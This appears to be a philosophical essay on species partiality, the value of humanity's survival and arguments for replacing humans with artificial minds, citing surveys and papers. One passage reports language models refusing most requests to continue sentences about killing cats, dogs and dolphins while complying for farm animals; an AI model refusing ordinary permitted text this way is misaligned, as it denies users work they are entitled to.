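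People seem to see some value in future lives as such. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola et al. (2022) found that participants thought it good, rather than neutral, to create new happy people. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was only 4.5 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint and 7 was "definitely better".

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese people whether human extinction within the next 100 years would be good or bad. In each sample, 66% to 70% said it would be bad and 7% to 9% said it would be good. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad, so suffering can't be their only objection. Their most common reasons also included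 the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Even so, Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight social issues, behind homelessness and law and order.

### Artificial minds

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) examined how people would react to robots that matched humans in appearance and mind. In one experiment, 204 participants saw a picture of a present-day robot or a human, and the researchers told some of those who saw a human that it was an advanced robot. Participants expected to feel less comfortable with the supposed robots than with the humans, although the pictures came from the same set. They still preferred the supposed robots to the present-day ones.

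Later experiments linked this discomfort to a belief that such robots lack intangible qualities, such as consciousness, a soul or the ability to experience meaning. People believed this because the robots had no biological origin. When the researchers described the robots as capable of consciousness, participants became more comfortable but still worried about what would remain distinctive about humans.

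"Speciesism" may be too strong a word for much of this. People who doubt that a machine is conscious have a defensible reason to show it less concern, and an alien could share that reason. Feeling uneasy around a robot receptionist is also different from giving its interests less weight. The last experiment better supports the charge of speciesism. When robots worked in hazardous places, participants thought them less able to understand harm and showed less moral concern for them. A dangerous job is no evidence about what a robot can understand, so people seem to have adjusted their beliefs to suit the robot's use. In earlier research, people likewise thought kangaroos less able to suffer after hearing them described as food.

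Several polls from 2026 touch on sharing a world with artificial minds, or losing it to them:

- Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans. In it, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all.
- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival.
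- In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 64% at least somewhat agreed that AI will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not.

None of these questions was about whether artificial minds should replace humans, and the answers are weak evidence of partiality. People can fear being killed, or object to a ruler they never chose, without favouring their own species. Opponents of legal rights for AI may doubt that it has any interests to protect. As with the longtermists, asking people to choose between equally good human and artificial futures would give better evidence.

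### What language models choose

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave seven language models from 2024 and 2025 some of the same tests. One was an attitude scale with items such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to". The models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, where 7 is the most speciesist score, while Americans had averaged about 3.6.

The models chose quite differently in another test, in which two boats are sinking, one carrying humans and the other dogs or pigs, and only one boat can be saved. They nearly always saved a single human, even when the other boat held 100 animals. Their preference for humans was stronger than that of adults, and far stronger than that of children aged 5 to 9. If a dog and a human stood to lose equally much, saving one human over 100 dogs would mean giving the human's interests at least 100 times the weight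 of a dog's, though a human usually has more to lose.

In the dilemmas about humans and chimpanzees with a fatal disease, none of the seven models favoured either patient when the two had equal mental capacity. Five favoured the chimpanzee when it was more capable than the human, and the other two had no preference. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models weigh mental capacity more heavily than species. That would explain the answers to the boat dilemmas, since the models may have treated dogs as having simpler minds. But the disease dilemmas drew attention to capacity, which may have increased its influence on the answers, and the questionnaires may have been in the models' training data.

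Capacity doesn't explain everything either. When the researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals, the models complied 59% of the time on average for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. This difference matches Western eating habits better than the animals' intelligence.

A language model that saves one human over 100 dogs is not favouring its own kind. Unless it is answering on behalf of its human users, its choice is like that of an alien captain who sails to the human town. The difference between answers on the scale and choices in the boat scenarios is also a reason for caution about surveys of people, because someone can reject a general statement about human superiority and still act on it in a particular case.

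### What can attitudes show?

If a poll showing that 78% of Americans would save the human were enough to justify that choice, a similar poll of Atlans could justify saving the Atlan. A species-relativist could accept this, but an absolutist would have to explain why only the American poll counted.

Caviola and colleagues conclude that prejudice explains part of the preference for humans. They allow that differences in mental capacity and partiality to one's group can arguably justify some priority, but say absolutism clearly seems like a bias. That may be correct, but it is a moral judgement that they did not measure. Their experiments show that people favour humans when minds are equal. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether species matters, on which Singer and Williams disagreed.

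The findings are more useful for testing the reasons people give for favouring humans. Someone who says humans come first because of their intelligence should also be willing to put the more intelligent of two humans first, and many people are not. The hazardous-work experiment similarly casts doubt on any low opinion of another mind that is convenient for the person who holds it.

### Do tribal origins discredit the preference?

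People readily favour those who share their nation, religion or politics. Caviola and colleagues suggest, while admitting that they are speculating, that the preference for humans extends this habit, which may have evolved because it kept people safe and helped them cooperate. A critic can turn this history into an argument:

1. The intuition that humans come first stems from a disposition to favour one's own group.
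2. That disposition spread because it helped our ancestors, and it would have helped them whether or not outsiders mattered less.
3. We would therefore have the intuition even if it were false.
4. So the fact that we have it is no evidence that it is true.

The usual reply is that this would also discredit love of family. Evolution favoured parents who cared for their children, and would have done so whether or not parents had any special moral reason to care. Few people would conclude that parents should stop putting their children first. *why i am not a successionist*, an essay against welcoming artificial minds as humanity's successors, also appeals to family. Its author calls a preference for one's own kind biologically hardwired, and would not kill or sterilise relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people.

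Most of us would also refuse to kill *strangers* to make room for better ones, so the essay's example doesn't show that partiality explains our refusal. The claim that the preference for humans is "hardwired" is also doubtful, since young children favour humans much less than adults do, which suggests that people learn much of the preference. Even if it were inborn, it could still be a bad one.

The comparison with family does show that an evolved origin isn't enough to discredit an attitude. Evolution presumably also gave us our horror of pain, which critics of speciesism rely on. But parents can appeal to more than an intuition, because they have a relationship with their children, who depend on them, however parental love evolved. Two humans who have never met share much less, as the case of the seventh cousin showed. If critics discredit the intuition that humans come first, love of family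 loses little of its justification, while loyalty to the species has to rely on a thin common history.

The argument weakens absolutism most. Someone who believes that humans matter more than equally intelligent aliens, and can cite only a strong feeling that they do, is relying on a feeling that people would probably have whether or not it were true. A species-relativist makes no claim about how much aliens matter. Learning where their loyalty to humans comes from doesn't show that it is misplaced, just as a father who learns why evolution made him love his daughter is still her father.

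## What would be lost if humanity ended?

People who are loyal to humanity usually want it to last, not only to help the humans alive now. If humanity ended and nothing took its place (no machines, aliens or altered descendants), would anything be lost besides the lives of the last people? And would the loss matter to everyone, or only to us?

### The last one per cent

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. In a world of 8 billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit nevertheless thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1% would also take away everything good that later generations might have had.

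Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Torres sorts views of extinction into three families by what they add to this:

- *Equivalence views* add nothing. Extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about, and if everyone freely decided not to have children, it need not be bad at all.
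- *Further-loss views*, such as Parfit's, hold that being extinct is bad too. Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but he thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable.
- *Pro-extinctionist views* hold that being extinct would be better than carrying on, because of the suffering in human lives or the harm humans do to other species. Hardly any of their defenders want to kill people. The philosopher David Benatar accepts only what he calls a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children.

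Torres, who leans toward an equivalence view, still thinks a catastrophe that ended humanity would be worse for its victims than other catastrophes, because they could no longer comfort each other by saying that it's not the end of the world. Benatar allows that the last people's lives might be so miserable that creating a few more people, to phase humanity out gradually, could be justified. So an equivalence theorist can take the despair of the last generations seriously, since living people would suffer it.

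### Losses that anyone could regret

Suppose a virus is about to make every human infertile but will kill nobody, and a passing alien captain has the cure. If humanity's end would be a loss from an impartial point of view, the captain has a reason to hand over the cure, however little they care about humans in particular.

One obvious loss would be the happiness of people who would never be born. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that if humanity lasted another 10 million years at a steady population, with lives of 100 years, there could be 500 trillion more people, or over 60,000 for each person now alive. Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, so if those future lives would be good on balance, total utilitarians would consider losing them far worse than the deaths of everyone alive today.

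Someone who sees no reason to create happy people need not count their absence as a loss. In an abstract on the Queen's University website, the philosopher Owen Clifton raises the further difficulty that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. If so, total happiness can't explain why losing a utopia would be terrible but losing a dystopia would not.

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) instead appeals to humanity's final value, or value for its own sake. Humans can reason, respond to moral considerations, make art and remember their history, and Frick thinks that recognising the value of such a species involves wanting it to survive. This resembles Cohen's attitude toward existing valuable things. Frick's view also explains why someone might want humanity to last without wanting the largest possible population, because people can cherish a thing without wanting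 more of it.

Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that Egypt can preserve the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes. Humans die, however, so humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. Frick's view therefore gives us a reason to create people, but it doesn't determine how many.

It is also unclear whether lasting longer is good in itself. In *A good exit*, Handfield compares two possible histories of the species that contain the same number of equally good lives. In one, a population the size of New York's lives for a fairly short time, while in the other, a population the size of Swindon's lasts far longer. Frick's view seems to favour the longer history, but Handfield sees no reason to prefer either. Neither reaction is much of an argument against the other, and people who value humanity for its own sake will probably be drawn to the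 longer history.

Parfit also described people who care most about the sciences, the arts and progress toward a just world. They would regret extinction because they expect humanity's highest achievements to lie ahead. This reason for wanting humanity to continue applies only while humanity can still improve. Hurka thinks Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his last two fights, and Handfield infers that a declining civilisation might also do better to stop.

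Handfield uses another example to ask whether the loss of existing works of art could matter by itself. A meteorite kills everyone. In one case, it also destroys all the art. In the other, the paintings in the Uffizi survive for some years with nobody to see them, but one person first gets a painful kick in the shins. Handfield finds it very hard to believe that saving the paintings would be worth the kick.

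### Projects that need successors

Other losses concern the people alive at the end. Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no difference exactly when humanity ends. A species has no natural lifespan, so it doesn't miss the later stages of life as a person who dies young does. But he thinks people reasonably want somebody to come after them and value what they did. He compares learning that extinction is near to planning to have children and then finding out that one can't. People working on a cure, a language or a political cause would learn that nobody was going to carry it on.

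In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler argues that humanity's survival matters more to us, in one specific sense, than our own does. People know that they will die and still find plenty worth doing, but he thinks they would find it much harder to see anything as mattering if they knew that everyone was about to disappear. This is partly a prediction about psychology, and it's more convincing for pursuits like cancer research than for dancing or eating with friends.

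Scheffler sometimes suggests that our activities keep their value only if humanity lasts forever. But humanity will certainly end, so if this were right, nothing would ever have had value. A more moderate view is that a project needs successors for a substantial but limited time. On this view, if everyone gave up philosophy tomorrow, a philosopher who had just died would lose more than Plato would, because Plato has already had centuries of successors.

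Handfield calls reasons of this kind partial, but admits the label is slightly too simple. A benevolent alien would also want the last humans' projects to succeed, and would have some reason to provide the cure for their sake. The reason is partial only in that it is stronger for the people whose projects they are.

These reasons also have little to do with biology. Handfield thinks that if unrelated aliens on the other side of the universe happened to complete a human symphony, this would do nothing for its composer, who needs successors who carry on the same tradition. Of the four readings of "own kind", this loss therefore concerns culture or shared values much more than species.

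### Handfield's tragic conflict

Humanity will go extinct sooner or later, so some generation will have to be the last, and its projects will go unfinished. By "the last generation" Handfield means everyone who would lose a good deal from a particular extinction, which may include several generations. Postponing extinction moves this loss from one group to another.

Handfield argues that the reasons for and against postponing humanity's end do not cancel out, because considerations about who is better or worse off always favour one more generation. Having successors would benefit the generation that now expects to be last. The people who would lack successors instead would never have existed without the postponement, so they cannot complain that it made them worse off.

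Impartial reasons are less dependable. Handfield assumes only that it is better for a population to exist if all its members' lives are good enough, and worse if all their lives are bad enough. A simple model shows how this can conflict with what the last generation wants:

well-being of a generation = private goods + shared goods

Private goods are those a generation produces and enjoys itself. Shared goods come from later generations carrying on its projects, so they require successors. Suppose the present generation has private goods worth 6 and would gain shared goods worth 5 if it had successors. But conditions are getting worse, and the next generation would have private goods worth −8 and no successors of its own.

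| | Present generation | Next generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 6 | Does not exist | 6 |
| Have one more generation | 6 + 5 = 11 | −8 | 3 |

Going on is better for the present generation but produces less total welfare than stopping. If the present generation gives its own good a weight of w, going on is worth 11w − 8 and stopping is worth 6w. The two are equal at w = 1.6, so a generation that gave its own good more weight than that would choose to have children who would wish they had never been born.

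If creating such people harms them, a constraint against harming the innocent for one's own benefit may forbid creating them, whatever the value of w. Handfield says extinction would then be compulsory.

The others in this example are human too. Partiality toward one's own generation, or its projects, favours continuing the species, and anyone who cared equally about all its members would want to spare the last ones. Handfield's conflict is therefore not between loyalty to humanity and concern for outsiders.

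Handfield thinks partial and impartial reasons will almost certainly conflict in this way if humanity survives long enough. The Sun will become a red giant in about five billion years, and the Earth will be too hot to live on long before that. People might move to other stars, but the universe will eventually run short of usable energy. The conflict arises only when every later generation would probably be wretched. Ten or twenty terrible generations wouldn't be enough, since happier ones might follow.

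There are several places to resist the argument:

- *The value of new lives.* Handfield sets aside theories on which typical additional lives make things worse, and these would favour extinction already. On other theories, it makes no difference to the value of the world which people exist. These would remove the impartial case for stopping, but at the price of denying that it is worse to fill a world with people in agony.
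- *Conservatism.* Cohen's bias toward keeping existing things gives people another reason to go on. Since Cohen allowed that other reasons could outweigh it, Handfield expects that enough misery would do so.
- *The projects themselves.* People with thousands of years' notice could choose projects they were able to finish. A generation that had done this would lose much less by being the last, and in the example it would stop if successors were worth only 1 to it and w were below 8.

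I find the last of these the most promising, though Handfield predicts that people would deceive themselves about whether the time had come.

### How much is humanity worth in itself?

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) objects to views like Frick's, on which humanity has a special value in addition to the welfare of future people. Scheffler also holds such a view, since he thinks we have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on our attachments. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard think past generations made sacrifices for posterity that will have been worthwhile only if posterity exists and has lives worth living.

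Defenders of these views generally agree that extinction would be better than an endless future of misery, so the special value must have a limit, but that limit is hard to locate. If the future held 500 slightly good lives (+1 each) and 500 slightly bad ones (−1 each), total welfare would be zero, and humanity's special value would make survival better than extinction. If one of the good lives were bad instead, the total would be −2, and it is unclear whether survival would still be better.

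If humanity has special value, its survival could be better than extinction even if the future held 500 slightly good lives and 500 slightly bad ones, worth 1 and −1 each. If replacing one good life with a bad one would mean survival was no longer better, humanity's special value is worth no more than the difference between those two lives. If survival would still be better, it must stop being better after enough further replacements. With a special value of 100, that would happen at 450 good lives and 550 bad ones. Fanciullo can find no principled reason to choose 100 rather than 40 or 400.

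A defender might say that the two outcomes are only imprecisely equal. Bach and Einstein may be imprecisely equal in genius, in that neither was greater and one more paper by Einstein would not have put him ahead. Survival and extinction could be imprecisely equal over a wide range of cases. Fanciullo replies that the range must end somewhere, and its endpoint would be just as arbitrary.

Fanciullo concedes that humanity might have this special value even if nobody can say how much. The same complaint applies to almost any attempt to weigh different kinds of value. Nobody knows exactly how much extra weight a friend should get, yet few people conclude that friends should get none. Adding up welfare is also less exact than it looks, since it requires a line between lives that are barely worth living and lives that fall just short. Fanciullo's argument shows that appealing to humanity's final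 value gives little guidance in close cases, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that humanity has no such value.

### Would the future be good?

Parfit wrote near the end of his life that our descendants might make the future very good. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that this is much weaker than saying they will, and asks what different theories of value imply if we count every being that matters morally.

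Animals make the answer much less certain. American farms produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007. Some writers think these birds have the worst lives of any farm animals, while others think their lives may be worth living because they have ample food and water. Humans also displace wild animals. Populations of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% over about forty years. This decline counts against human survival if wild animals usually have good lives, but it may count in favor if hunger, disease and predators make most of their lives bad.

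| What makes an outcome better? | How human survival might be good | How human survival might be bad |
|---|---|---|
| More total welfare | Vast numbers of happy people | Suffering on farms, and the loss of many wild animals with decent lives |
| More welfare above a positive threshold for each life | Many very good lives, and fewer animals below the threshold | Many lives that are worth living but fall below the threshold |
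| Higher average welfare | Even poor human lives might raise the average, if animals' lives have mostly been bad | People or animals whose lives are below the average |
| Higher average achievement | Greater art and science to come | A long decline after the best work |
| Keeping valuable things | Humanity continues | Humans destroy other species |

The last row is a problem for Frick's view. Anyone who wants to preserve humanity because it is a valuable existing thing should presumably want to preserve other species too, and humans are driving many of them extinct. Mogensen also cites Robert Nozick's remark that, after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. The remark shows that humanity's worth is open to dispute, though not everyone will accept such a harsh judgment of a whole species when most of its members had no part in the crime.

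There is a separate problem for people who think that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. They may hope to say that the missing people would be no loss but the end of humanity would be. Mogensen uses three outcomes to show why this is difficult:

| Outcome | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Does not exist |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

Outcome 3 only adds a happy person to outcome 1, so on this view it is not better than outcome 1. But outcome 3 is better than outcome 2, since it has both more welfare and more equality. If outcome 2 were better than outcome 1, outcome 3 would also be better than outcome 1, which would contradict the view. So outcome 2 is not better than outcome 1, even though Ann is better off in it. The only other change is the addition of Ben, which is supposed to be neutral but has cancelled Ann's gain. In the same way,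 billions of supposedly neutral lives might cancel whatever is good about humanity's survival.

Neutral lives can also cancel out bad things. Mogensen shows by similar reasoning that adding happy people alongside miserable ones need not make the world worse. Extinction is therefore not necessarily best even if happy lives count for nothing and miserable ones count against the future, though critics often say it must be.

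Suffering on farms is a weak argument for extinction, because humans could stop keeping chickens in bad conditions without ceasing to exist. Handfield argues similarly that as long as we can make the lives of wretched future generations better, that is what we have reason to do.

Partiality can also change whether survival or extinction seems better. If humanity's future gave humans 100 units of welfare and took 150 from animals, an impartial observer who added up welfare would prefer extinction, while anyone who gave human welfare a weight (w) above 1.5 relative to animal welfare would prefer survival. But defending that preference would mean defending a harm to animals, and partiality justifies harm much less readily than it justifies a preference in whom to help.

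### What would have to end?

Biologists would say that humans were extinct when the last member of *Homo sapiens* had died. Finneron-Burns argues that this isn't what most people who worry about the end of humanity have in mind, and offers three cases in which the species survives:

- *Last Man Standing.* A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population.
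- *The Stupid Virus.* A virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. People still exist but have no complex language, art or science.
- *Hell on Earth.* Everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

She thinks that in each case humanity has ended although humans remain. Frick gives a similar example, in which each generation starts from scratch without knowing that any earlier one existed. He thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would then be gone.

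Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of human bodies along with reason, culture and flourishing. Her definition helps with Parfit's comparison, which depends on what the survivors of the smaller war could do. Torres cites estimates that a population needs between 150 and 40,000 people to keep enough genetic diversity, so 80 million survivors would be more than enough to sustain the species. But if they could never rebuild a culture, the war that killed 99% of people would already have destroyed most of what Parfit feared losing through extinction.

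The definition works less well for Hell on Earth. If the world government fell after a century and people began to flourish again, it would seem more natural to say that humanity had survived the century with a life not worth having than that it had gone extinct and come back. This allows that extinction might have been better. The definition fits the Stupid Virus better, because people who could no longer reason would have lost the abilities that Frick values, not just the chance to enjoy them.

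The most controversial part of Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity is that it requires human bodies. She recognises that anyone defending this requirement has to explain why bodies matter if machines could think, create and flourish as humans do. Her answer, borrowed from Williams, is that it matters to us that humans do these things, even if it makes no difference to the universe who does them. On her definition, humanity would have ended even if machines carried on everything humans had cared about. Bostrom would say that it had survived, because he defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth.

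## Should humans agree to be replaced by minds with better lives?

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Shiller (2017) argues that humans should bring about their own extinction once they can design artificial creatures that would carry on everything humans care about, live much better lives than humans do, and use resources more efficiently. The purpose would be to free resources for these creatures. He calls this view the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

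Shiller says that his argument does not justify forcing replacement on living people or require anyone to commit suicide. People could have artificial children instead of human ones, or each human generation could be much smaller than the one before. The last humans need not be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial descendants. He would not stop anyone from having natural children. He leaves open whether humanity has a duty to replace itself, and claims only that this would be the good and decent thing to do.

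### Shiller's premises

Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and a capacity for joy. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices. Evolution shaped us to survive rather than to be happy, so we age, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly, but a designer would not have to copy these traits.

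Shiller's moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we ought to make a fairly small sacrifice when it would make future generations much better off, even if this changes who those future beings are. The last clause is there because large policies affect who meets whom and which children they have. If we save fuel for people living in 2200, most of them will be people who would not have existed if we had burned it, so we can't say that we made anyone in particular better off.

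Shiller defends this principle by comparing it with one most people already accept, that we should not improve our own lives in ways that harm future generations far more than they help us. He thinks it would be wrong to go on warming the planet for profit, even if the people who suffered would not have existed otherwise. But when our choice determines who will exist, avoiding harm to the future can only mean avoiding a lower level of well-being. As far as Shiller can see, any reason to avoid the lower level is also a reason to choose the higher one.

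One could resist this step by holding that we owe whoever comes next a decent life and nothing more. Ruining the climate would violate this duty, but having human children with ordinarily good lives would not, however much happier artificial children might be. On this view, however, it would also be permissible to leave people a barely decent world when a little restraint would have left them a splendid one. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong to leave them the worse world accepts much of Shiller's principle.

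Shiller also draws on Savulescu's argument that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Shiller thinks the same reasoning favours an artificial child if it would have a better life than a human one, and that what the child is made of makes no moral difference. But Savulescu was writing about medical choices in ordinary human reproduction, and he later helped to defend partiality for humanity, which would give parents a reason to resist extending his argument to artificial children.

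### How partial would someone have to be?

Imagine that the same resources could support either 100 humans with a welfare of 10 each or 200 artificial minds with a welfare of 20 each. Total welfare would be 1,000 for the humans and 4,000 for the artificial minds, so an impartial person who added up welfare would choose the artificial minds. Someone who gave extra weight to human welfare would keep the humans only if they counted it more than four times as much as artificial welfare.

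That is a high weight to give a species. Lange's example of the old friend and the stranger required a weight of only 2.5, and few people think they owe more to a human they will never meet than to an old friend.

Counting the loss to people alive now would lower this figure a little. Suppose each of 100 living people would lose 5 units of welfare by being the last generation, because nobody would carry on their projects. Replacement would then be worth 4,000 − 500w, and keeping the humans would be better whenever w was above about 2.7. But this loss occurs only once, while every later generation of artificial minds enjoys the gain, so over ten generations the break-even weight rises to about 3.8. Shiller likewise thinks that the case for replacement is much stronger if the better lives can go on indefinitely. If artificial children grew up in a human tradition and took up its unfinished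 work, the last humans might lose very little.

Doubts about the technology make more difference than this. If there were only a 25% chance that the artificial minds could feel anything, their expected welfare would be 1,000, the same as the humans'. Shiller calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created a mind, although he points out that this doubt does not affect the moral question. A mistake would also be permanent, because an extinct species could not correct it. If the future is long, waiting a century to find out would sacrifice comparatively little. So a person could accept all of Shiller's moral premises and still oppose replacement for a long time.

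The number of minds might be uncertain too. Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* sets several conditions for accepting AI successors, including consciousness and a society of clearly distinct individuals. If the 200 artificial minds were one mind running on 200 computers, their total might be nearer 20 than 4,000. Alexander also wants successors to have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He notes that almost any goal would give a machine some reason to study physics, but not necessarily to make music.

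The weight of 4 also depends on treating the artificial minds as if they already had a claim to exist. The captain's aliens are already sick, and passing them by discounts their interests, but people who decline to create artificial minds discount no one's interests. If nobody has a duty to create happy beings, then neither the 100 future humans nor the 200 artificial minds have a claim to exist, and even a slight preference for humans could be enough to justify choosing them. This may be the best defence of a human future for someone whose partiality toward the species is weak, but it requires rejecting the Future Beneficence Principle and has the same limits as the earlier reply about super-beneficiaries.

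### Imperfection, improvement and variety

Shiller considers three objections about what humans add to the world. One is that struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth. He agrees that overcoming obstacles can make a life better, but doubts that humans happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. If some weaknesses do improve a life, a designer could include those and leave out harms such as cancer.

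Another objection is that medicine and genetics could improve humans instead. Shiller expects that repairing a body nobody designed for repair would be harder than starting afresh. Even perfected humans would need food, land and living space, so the same resources would support fewer humans than artificial minds. In the example, raising human welfare from 10 to 20 would bring the humans' total to 2,000, half the artificial minds' total.

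The objection from variety is harder to answer. People protect gorillas and blue whales to preserve variety, without supposing that these animals have the best possible lives, and they might protect humanity for the same reason. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans do, and that humans have been a disaster for other species. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. He adds that if the human species is worth preserving, a small number of humans in a few communities would be enough.

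*Alignment and succession* makes this last reply less convincing with a comparison to a forest that advanced technology has improved. Its trees grow handholds and walkways, glowing mushrooms light the paths at night, nothing bites, and the wolves never attack people. Someone could be delighted by this forest and still not want it to replace every other forest. Most people who feel this way would also not be satisfied with keeping one natural grove behind a fence. They value the forests that exist, as Cohen valued existing things, and want them to flourish on a larger scale than a single grove could.

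In a footnote, Shiller extends his argument to other species. He says it is about as plausible that we should replace *all* animal life on earth with artificial creatures, which would end suffering in the wild. Readers who find that conclusion harder to accept than human extinction evidently object to something other than a loss to their own kind.

### Must a utilitarian want humans to last?

People who want to delay advanced AI often argue that it could end humanity, and that losing all future generations would be far worse than making people wait longer for new medicines. Barnett argues in *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* that this reasoning is less utilitarian than it looks. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but AI systems that displaced humans might build one. As Barnett's earlier essay *Analyzing the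 moral value of unaligned AIs* explains, hedonistic utilitarians think that beings matter if they are conscious, so they can't treat a future full of conscious machines as empty. Barnett allows that a utilitarian could defend delay in other ways, for example by arguing that AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, but thinks people rarely do.

A reader commenting on *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* said that Barnett had made a very strong claim, that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one, and had given no evidence for it. The reader also objected to using the word "speciesism" to shift the burden of proof.

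This objection is much stronger against Barnett than against Shiller. Shiller's artificial minds have a welfare of 20 because somebody designed them to live well. Barnett writes about systems with goals their makers did not intend, and their welfare might be 20, 2, or below zero. Future humans will at least inherit our genes and much of our culture, so we know more about what their lives will be like.

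A utilitarian could also support a short delay without giving humans any extra weight. If the future will last 1,000 generations, delaying it by one generation loses about 0.1% of its value. The delay is worth it if it raises the chance of a good future by more than about 0.1 percentage points, whoever lives in that future. This assumes that waiting would help, which Barnett's side may doubt. But Barnett is right that "there would be no more humans" is not a utilitarian reason. People who find it decisive, like the longtermists JKM criticised, are relying on partiality or on the view that humanity has special value.

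### Team Humanity

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, tries to oppose replacement on the basis of welfare alone. He wants resistance to replacement, which he calls "Team Humanity", to be open to people who don't believe in values besides welfare or in constraints.

Most theories about welfare favour replacing humans with the artificial minds. Total and average views both do, and so does prioritarianism, which gives extra importance to benefits for the worse off. A prioritarian might count each individual's welfare by its square root, so that doubling someone's welfare less than doubles its value. If the 100 humans each had a welfare of 10 and the 200 artificial minds each had 20, the humans would be worth about 316 in total and the artificial minds about 894. Giving priority to the badly off doesn't favour the humans here, because whoever creates an artificial mind instead of a human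 creates somebody better off.

Hong's proposal is to apply the same idea to groups. First add up the welfare within each group, then take the square root (or some other function with diminishing returns) of each group's total, and add the results:

value = √(total welfare of humans) + √(total welfare of artificial minds)

As one group gains more, each further unit it receives counts for less. In the example, the best division gives a fifth of the resources to humans, enough to support 20 of them, and the rest to artificial minds, enough to support 160.

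| Theory | 100 humans | 20 humans and 160 artificial minds | 200 artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 1,000 | 3,400 | 4,000 |
| Average welfare | 10 | 18.9 | 20 |
| Prioritarianism (square roots) | 316 | 779 | 894 |
| Group prioritarianism (square roots) | 31.6 | 70.7 | 63.2 |

Hong supports the idea with an example about polar bears. A nature reserve would let 100 bears live with 5 units of welfare each per year, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each. The mall would produce twice as much welfare, but many people would think it worse to build it and lose the bears. Hong explains this judgment as fairness to a group that has less, though believers in biodiversity would say that variety is valuable in itself.

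An artificial mind that accepted Hong's theory would have the same reason as a human to keep some humans around, and both would have a similar reason to keep the bears, so this is not partiality. The theory favors keeping humans because their total would be low, and it would count against them if their total became the highest.

How much protection humans get depends heavily on the function. If artificial minds turned resources into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently as humans, using square roots would leave humans about 0.1% of the resources, which is close to the small communities that Shiller would allow. Using logarithms would give each group half, however efficient the artificial minds were. Hong doesn't claim to know which function is right.

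The theory also needs a way to decide what counts as a group. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, and the total view if everyone belongs to one group. In both cases, replacement again comes out as the better option. Hong suggests grouping individuals by differences that explain large gaps in welfare, as the difference between humans and super-efficient minds would.

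New groups raise a further problem. Suppose a society with a total welfare of 1,000 starts to mistreat its bald members slightly, so that they become a distinct group with a total of 490 and everyone else has 500. The square root of 1,000 is 31.6, but the two groups' square roots add up to 44.5, so the mistreatment would count as an improvement. To avoid this, Hong adds that worlds containing different groups can't be ranked against each other. This undercuts Shiller's argument, because nobody then has a reason to create a group of artificial minds. But the theory can no longer count it as a loss when a society creates an oppressed group. Read strictly, the rule would also stop us from ranking a world that had lost its humans below one that had kept them. Hong could perhaps avoid this by counting a group's past members, since he already thinks that a group's history affects what it should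 receive.

Hong admits that the theory can favour a few royals over an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. He also says that he adopts the rule about new groups in the interests of humanity. A theory built to reach a conclusion may still be true, but it gives people who doubted the conclusion little reason to change their minds.

### The appeal to family

The argument in Nina Panickssery's 2025 essay *why i am not a successionist* doesn't depend on any such theory. Panickssery agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She prefers her own kind in the way she prefers her own family, and doesn't expect strangers to prefer her family to theirs. In the terms used earlier, her reason is agent-relative. Successionism is the view that humanity should welcome artificial minds as its successors even if humans die out. She objects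 to it because it leaves no room for this preference.

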